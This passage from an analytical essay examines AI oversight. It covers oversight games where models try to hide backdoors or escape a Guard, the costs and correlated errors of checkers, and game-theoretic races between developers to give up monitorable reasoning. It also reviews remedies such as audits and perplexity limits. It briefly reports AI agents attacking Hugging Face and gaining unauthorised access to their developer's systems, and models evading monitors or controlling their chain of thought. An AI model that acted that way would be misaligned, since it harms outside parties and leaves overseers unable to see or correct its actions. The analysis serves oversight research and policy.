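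Each model received one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. The researchers compared these with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They then fitted lines to the results and estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model's general rating were 400 points higher than the overseer's:

| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
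|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the rest, but a judge could score 50 percent in it by flipping a coin. The estimates generally fall further as the gap widens, and they already include the benefit of overseeing in stages. In staged oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, so if each of five stages works 90 percent of the time, the whole chain works only 59 percent of the time.

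The exact percentages deserve little weight. The researchers told the models to be deceptive, and the hidden flaws were often obvious to people. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest attackers won only about half their games against the weakest Guards. This is hard to reconcile with a 10 percent success rate for oversight, which seems to depend on extending the fitted lines well beyond the games' actual results.

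In the main debate test, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters had no clear advantage. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from general ability than Guards did, mainly because stronger attackers were better at writing flaws that worked. Those flaws were no harder to spot. Engels and colleagues recommend forms of oversight in which the overseer gains more from intelligence than the attacker does. Proof checking is an extreme case because the kernel applies the same rules however capable the prover is.

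Zhang and colleagues found in 2026 that the value of one model's approval of another's answers also depends on which two models are paired.

### What machine checking costs

Checking a proof takes much less work than finding it, but it can still require a lot of computing power. When Xena's writer looked at Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem at the company's request, the writer's computer ran out of memory. Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A check is less independent when the checker depends on the prover's developer for the computer as well as the proof.

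A debate needs at least two capable models for every question. In prover-estimator debate, the guaranteed limit on the estimator's computation grows roughly eightfold with each extra claim in a step. The main factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten. Real estimators might need far less computation, but the guarantee is useful in practice only if each step has few claims.

False alarms waste people's time. Suppose a model gets 20 of 1,000 answers wrong, and a critic flags 18 of those and 5 percent of the correct answers, which is 49. Someone has to read 67 criticisms to catch 18 errors. If a better model makes only two errors, the critic still flags about 50 correct answers, so the reader does nearly as much work to catch at most two errors. False alarms from Lean waste less of people's time because, although it may reject a sound argument for a missing step, the AI can fill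 the gap and try again.

The most serious problem is that a checker may make the same mistakes as the model it checks, especially if both learned from similar data. Suppose a model makes 50 errors and a checker misses a fifth of them, which leaves 10. A second checker that also misses a fifth, independently of the first, would leave only 2. But if half of the 50 errors come from a misunderstanding that all three models share, those 25 get past both checkers, and the second checker only reduces the remaining errors from 30 to 26.

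Lean's kernel is not trained, so it can't pick up a misunderstanding from training data, but the AI that writes the proof can. If that AI also writes the formal statement, the same misunderstanding may end up in both. It is safer for a person, or at least a model with different training, to write the statement.

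## How competition between developers affects checkability

A check can be worth its cost to everyone an AI system affects, and still no developer may be willing to pay for it. The developer bears the cost, much of the benefit goes to other people, and a rival that skips the check can sell a cheaper or more capable model. The argument that competition erodes checkability has four steps:

1. Buyers compare models by benchmark scores and price, because they can't easily see how checkable a model is.
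2. Checkability costs something, such as a few points of accuracy or some extra computation.
3. When nobody catches a failure in time, much of the harm falls on people other than the developer. Rivals suffer too if the public loses trust in AI.
4. Each developer therefore gives up more checkability than it would if it had to bear all of the harm.

### A game with two developers

Suppose developers A and B share a market worth 20 units of profit, and each releases either a checkable model or an opaque one. These figures are invented:

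- If both make the same choice, each earns 10. If only one goes opaque, its model scores better at a lower price, and it takes 3 units of sales from the other.
- A checkable model costs its developer 1 extra unit.
- Each opaque model does 8 units of expected damage through undetected failures. Its own developer suffers 2 of these, the rival 2 and outsiders 4.

| | B checkable | B opaque |
|---|---|---|
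| **A checkable** | A 9, B 9 | A 4, B 11 |
| **A opaque** | A 11, B 4 | A 6, B 6 |

Whatever B does, A earns 2 units more with an opaque model (11 instead of 9, or 6 instead of 4). The same is true for B. Both therefore choose opaque models and earn 6 each, although each would have earned 9 if neither had, and outsiders lose 8. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The 2 units come from a simple sum:

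gain from going opaque = sales won + cost saved − damage to the developer itself = 3 + 1 − 2

The race continues as long as this number is positive. The number excludes damage to the rival and to outsiders, however large.

The example also assumes that opaque models are more dangerous. If they did no extra damage, both developers would earn 10 instead of 9 by going opaque, nobody else would lose anything, and giving up checkability would be the right choice. It also assumes that buyers reward the opaque model, and that each developer chooses only once, with no agreement and without seeing the other's choice.

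Real developers release new models every few months, so they can respond to each other. Suppose each stays checkable until the other goes opaque, then goes opaque permanently. A developer that goes opaque first earns 11 instead of 9 once, but 6 instead of 9 in every later generation. Staying checkable is the better choice if the developer gives each generation at least 40 percent of the weight it gives the one before. If the rival needs two generations to notice, the minimum rises to about 63 percent. Cooperation therefore depends on how quickly developers can find out what their rivals have done, and they normally keep their designs secret.

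### The alignment tax and the race to be first

The cost in this game is a kind of *alignment tax*. In a 2019 talk, *Current Work in AI Alignment*, the researcher Paul Christiano described the tax as whatever a developer gives up by insisting on an aligned system. Nobody has a reason to build the unaligned system if the tax is zero, while a developer that insists on alignment gets nothing useful if the tax is total. People can address the problem by lowering the tax or by making developers more willing to accept it.

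Jan Leike later distinguished three burdens of alignment: lost model performance, the money and labour required, and delayed release. Delay may matter most in a race. A developer with a one-month lead loses it by spending six weeks on monitoring tests, even if the tests cost almost nothing and leave the model as capable as before.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2013) modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its speed is its capability minus its safety, and the fastest team wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster.

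With two teams that know each other's capabilities, the result is easy to work out. Suppose the leader is ahead by *d* and chooses safety *s*. The follower can win by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − *d*, which is worth about *s* − *d* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower prefers to cut safety if

*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > *d*/*e*

So the safest the leader can be without tempting the follower to overtake is *d*/*e*, the lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If the teams hate losing to each other as much as they hate disaster (*e* = 1), the same lead gives an 80 percent chance. A leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity can choose full safety.

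Armstrong and colleagues found that more enmity between teams makes disaster more likely, and that having more teams can too. Surprisingly, they also found that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind also knows exactly what it could gain by taking fewer safety precautions.

The model makes the extreme assumptions that one team wins everything and that every precaution slows a team down. It describes today's market for AI models poorly, since several companies sell to the same customers at once, but it may fit the race to automate AI research better. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because the company sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Pachocki adds that this doesn't mean greatly accelerating such research is the right choice for researchers collectively.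 The situation Pachocki describes resembles a prisoner's dilemma.

### Why checkability might sell

The market may not work like this, because many customers want checkable work for their own benefit. For example, a law firm might be choosing between two AI models to review contracts. One is right 98 percent of the time but gives only its conclusions, so a lawyer spends an hour rereading each contract. The other is right 95 percent of the time but points to the clause behind each conclusion, so the lawyer needs only ten minutes. At $200 an hour, the less accurate model saves about $167 of the lawyer's time per contract. If the lawyer misses no more errors with that model than with the other, the firm should be happy to pay extra for it.

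A developer also has its own reasons to want a model it can monitor. It is often one of the model's heaviest users, so a misbehaving model can harm it directly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Suspicious Minds* (Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter, 2026), they also gained unauthorised access to OpenAI's own systems.

Readable reasoning also helps developers find faults in their models. Pachocki calls chain-of-thought monitoring an extremely important tool for studying how OpenAI's models behave in situations their training didn't cover. A developer that loses this tool may take longer to work out why a model keeps failing and therefore improve it more slowly.

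Doubts about monitoring can hold back a model's release. Micah Carroll, a researcher at OpenAI, expects monitorability and control to become a major bottleneck for responsible developers quite soon, because the more capable a slightly misaligned model is, the more harm it could do.

Each of these arguments changes a different number in the game:

| Change to the example | Gain from going opaque |
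|---|---|
| No change | 3 + 1 − 2 = 2 |
| Buyers stop favouring the opaque model | 0 + 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Readable reasoning saves its developer 3 units of debugging | 3 + (1 − 3) − 2 = −1 |
| Doubts about monitoring delay the opaque model, which costs 3 units | 3 + 1 − 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Courts make the developer pay 3 of the 4 units that outsiders lose | 3 + 1 − (2 + 3) = −1 |

Any one of these changes is enough to end the race, and smaller changes could add up to the same effect. The race can end even if buyers still slightly favour the opaque model, as long as it wins less than 1 unit of sales.

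The argument works much better for checkable answers than for reasoning that would expose a dangerous model. The law firm sees the benefit of a cited clause on every contract, but it cannot tell when a model's chain of thought would have revealed a rare act of sabotage, and most of the victims might not be its clients. A free market could therefore supply plenty of citations and tests while developers let their models become harder to monitor.

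### What buyers choose

There is little direct evidence on how much buyers will pay for checkability. In maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people were willing to pay for a highlighted route. This supports the view that the market rewards checkability, but few products are as easy to check as a maze.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The same kind of training lowered scores on some public benchmarks, which the researchers called an alignment tax. They could reduce the loss by mixing in some of the original training. A developer can therefore lose points on benchmarks and still have a more attractive product. However, people were choosing the answers they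 preferred, which may not be the answers they could check.

Some users value readable reasoning. In 2025, after OpenAI's o3-mini repeatedly failed at a task, a programmer tried Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose chain of thought was visible. The programmer read it, saw that the model needed more room to work through one step, and switched to Claude for that task. Such users make readability a selling point, but they may be a small minority.

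Most buyers of OpenAI's reasoning models couldn't have made that choice on the same basis, because OpenAI hid the chain of thought from the start. Pachocki says this was mainly to protect the reasoning from pressure to look acceptable, and also to stop competitors from training their own models on it. The first reason is a good one, but hiding the reasoning also means customers can't see it getting worse and switch to another developer.

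Buyers also seem to care a great deal about cost and convenience. Kahn reports that many businesses were complaining about the price of the most advanced models when OpenAI adopted recurrent depth, which needs less computing power for each request. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) describes fans delighted that Astra could finish tasks with very little human help. Neither report measures what people would give up for better monitoring. A much better test would be to sell two versions of one model, one cheaper and one easier to check, and see which one customers bought.

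### The reaction to GPT-6 Astra

Astra became a concrete case for debate in the field because it was reported to use recurrent depth and OpenAI's own tests found it harder to monitor. Hashim reports that before OpenAI had explained how limited the technique was, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

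Several experts in Kahn's article worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin thought other companies would probably find the technique soon and might not put monitorability ahead of efficiency. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of advanced AI, told Pachocki that developers already seemed to be in something of a race to the bottom, even with the depth of Astra's computation kept low.

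Pachocki's public reply, also quoted in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), warned against a "race into unmonitorability". Pachocki feared in particular that confused reporting would set off the race. This fear doesn't fit the game above, in which each developer goes opaque whatever it believes about the other. A false rumour can start a race only among developers who would stay checkable as long as their rivals did.

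A small change to the game produces developers like that. Suppose a developer that goes opaque alone attracts scrutiny from customers and regulators, which lowers its payoff by 3 units, but the scrutiny disappears once both developers are opaque. Going opaque alone now earns 8, which is less than the 9 from staying checkable. But if a developer thinks its rival has gone opaque, it expects to earn 6 by following and only 4 by staying checkable. The developers can therefore settle into both being checkable or both being opaque, depending on what they believe about each other.

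Whether honest public information could prevent a race depends on which game is closer to the truth. It might be enough in the version with scrutiny, but information alone does nothing in the original version, because each developer would go opaque even if it knew for certain that its rival hadn't.

OpenAI also promised in Astra's system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The card doesn't give the limit, so outsiders can't tell how close Astra is to it. The AI safety communicator Rob Miles predicted that OpenAI would keep going further, because there is no clear place to stop. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wasn't too worried by a model with twice the depth of GPT-4, but thought the risk of gradually moving towards many loops was very bad.

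However, OpenAI's system card reports that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall, and that the evidence of it evading monitors came largely from tests that told it to do so. A developer could reasonably release a better-behaved model that is somewhat harder to monitor. But every competitor can make the same argument for its own next model, and worse monitoring makes it harder to confirm that a model is better behaved.

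Pachocki wrote soon afterwards that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* calls this odd coming from the head of research at the company releasing models fastest. But someone can sincerely want everyone to slow down without wanting to slow down alone. Pachocki did say that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary.

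This is good evidence that people close to the industry expect competitive pressure on monitorability, but much weaker evidence that the pressure has already changed what developers build. OpenAI attributes most of the decline in Astra's monitorability to greater capability, and that kind of decline could happen even to a developer with no rivals.

### Limits, tests and audits

The most direct remedy is for developers to agree on a limit to unwritten reasoning. OpenAI's Tomek Korbak said he would love the leading labs to commit never to train a large model that nobody can monitor. A limit on depth would be fairly easy to define, since engineers can count the steps a design allows. But it wouldn't cover the unwritten reasoning that comes from better training, and outsiders would need access to the design to check compliance.

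Some people doubt that such an agreement is worth having. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued that chain-of-thought monitoring is too brittle for the industry to coordinate around. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that developers shouldn't break a useful tool before they have a replacement just because it will break eventually. Shavit seems right, as long as the agreement doesn't replace work on better methods.

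Published tests address the first step of the race argument, that buyers can't see how checkable a model is. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets from OpenAI's monitorability tests, along with code for computing the score (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). If every developer reported results on the same tests, a bank choosing between two agents could compare them. But a developer could also raise its model's score by training on the published questions, without making the model any easier to monitor in real use. Some tests would therefore have to stay secret, and someone other than the developer would have to run them.

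Outside auditors could run those tests, and could also catch developers' mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed Claude Mythos Preview's chain of thought to its training signal in about 8 percent of training episodes. This was at least the second independent incident of this kind at the company. An engineering error can break a developer's promise to leave reasoning out of the reward, and a company in a hurry has less time to check for such errors.

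Competition also limits what auditors can tell the public. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and how much its findings depended on the missing evidence. Readers can therefore see where they have to trust METR, and this is much better than having to trust Anthropic.

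That audit was about the speed of research, but an audit of monitorability would run into the same problem, because rivals would like to copy details such as the number of loops in a model.

### Pacing capability by perplexity

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a different limit, on capability itself. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a measure that developers could compare and use for shared safety standards. Developers would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and each would commit not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to meet an agreed milestone.

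This would change the game because a developer that let monitorability fall would have to stop at the next limit, delaying its own next model. In the table of changes, this delay is the loss of 3 units that ends the race. A limit would also directly slow one cause of the decline in monitorability, since models with lower perplexity can generally do more without writing out their reasoning.

Perplexity has drawbacks as a limit, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports publishing the figures but objects that perplexity reflects only a model's initial training and that differences between developers' methods make their scores hard to compare.

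OpenAI's figures illustrate the first objection. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar perplexity. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed almost all of that progress.

Differences in how models split text into tokens are one cause of the second problem. Suppose two models each give a short text a total probability of 1/64. If one splits the text into three tokens and the other into two, their perplexities are 4 and 8, although they predict the text equally well. Measuring uncertainty per character would avoid this, but developers would also have to keep the shared test text out of everyone's training data.

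Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress could continue under a cap on perplexity. Among reasoning models released for anyone to run, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as capability at the frontier, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov is unsure whether this result applies to the leading companies. If it does, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, and it might slow progress by less, because developers who couldn't improve the initial training would put more effort into other improvements.

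Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls perplexity an excellent research tool but objects that a limit based on it would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push developers towards more reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning could hurt monitorability, since OpenAI found in November that it can make models better at controlling what they write in their chains of thought. A limit meant to give monitoring time to catch up might therefore weaken it. Developers could guard against this by also measuring how well models control their chains of thought and how much they reason without writing it down, and stopping if either rose too far.

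The exchange is some evidence against the most pessimistic view of competition between developers. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though he acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. Twelve days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in return and offered to work on shared measures. This behavior is consistent with developers being willing to cooperate as long as their rivals do.

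Developers give up far less by sharing figures than by holding back a model, but Armstrong and colleagues' result suggests a risk. If developers publish how close they are to each other without agreeing on a limit, the one just behind learns how small a cut in safety would let it catch up.

### What is binding

Nearly all of these remedies were voluntary in December 2026. OpenAI chose to set its limit on further decline and can change it. Its published tests and both companies' perplexity figures are also voluntary. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how well the company oversees its AI agents. It also proposes placing outside evaluators within the company to verify its practices, but Anthropic decides whether to let them in.

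Governments had mostly encouraged such efforts without requiring them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pointed out that labs had agreed under a White House accord to establish standards and best practices, and suggested that perplexity could be part of them. That agreement doesn't yet limit what labs can do. Britain's AISI likewise states in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it isn't seeking to impose requirements, although the practices it develops with companies could later inform formal standards.

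In 2025, Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki, asked developers to evaluate and report how monitorable their models are. According to Constantin, under the EU's code of practice developers report this in a filing to the AI Office, which supervises the most general AI models. Signing the code is voluntary, but it is one way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding law. A filing gives the regulator information that rivals and buyers may never see. By itself, it doesn't set a minimum level of monitorability.

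Liability would instead make developers pay for harm to outsiders. In the example, the race ends once the developer has to pay more than 2 of the 4 units that outsiders lose. But victims usually have to prove what went wrong. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together the Hugging Face attack. If a model leaves no readable reasoning, its developer may be harder to sue, so ordinary liability could reward developers for making their models opaque. A law could counter this by presuming a developer is at fault if it can't produce a usable record of what its model did.

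Pachocki wants to turn companies' safety commitments into widely mandated standards for continued development. Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. A mandatory minimum for monitorability would not depend on victims winning in court, and a developer that met it would not lose sales to a domestic rival that didn't. The minimum would still need a test that developers can't easily game, and it would do little about competitors in countries that refused to adopt it.
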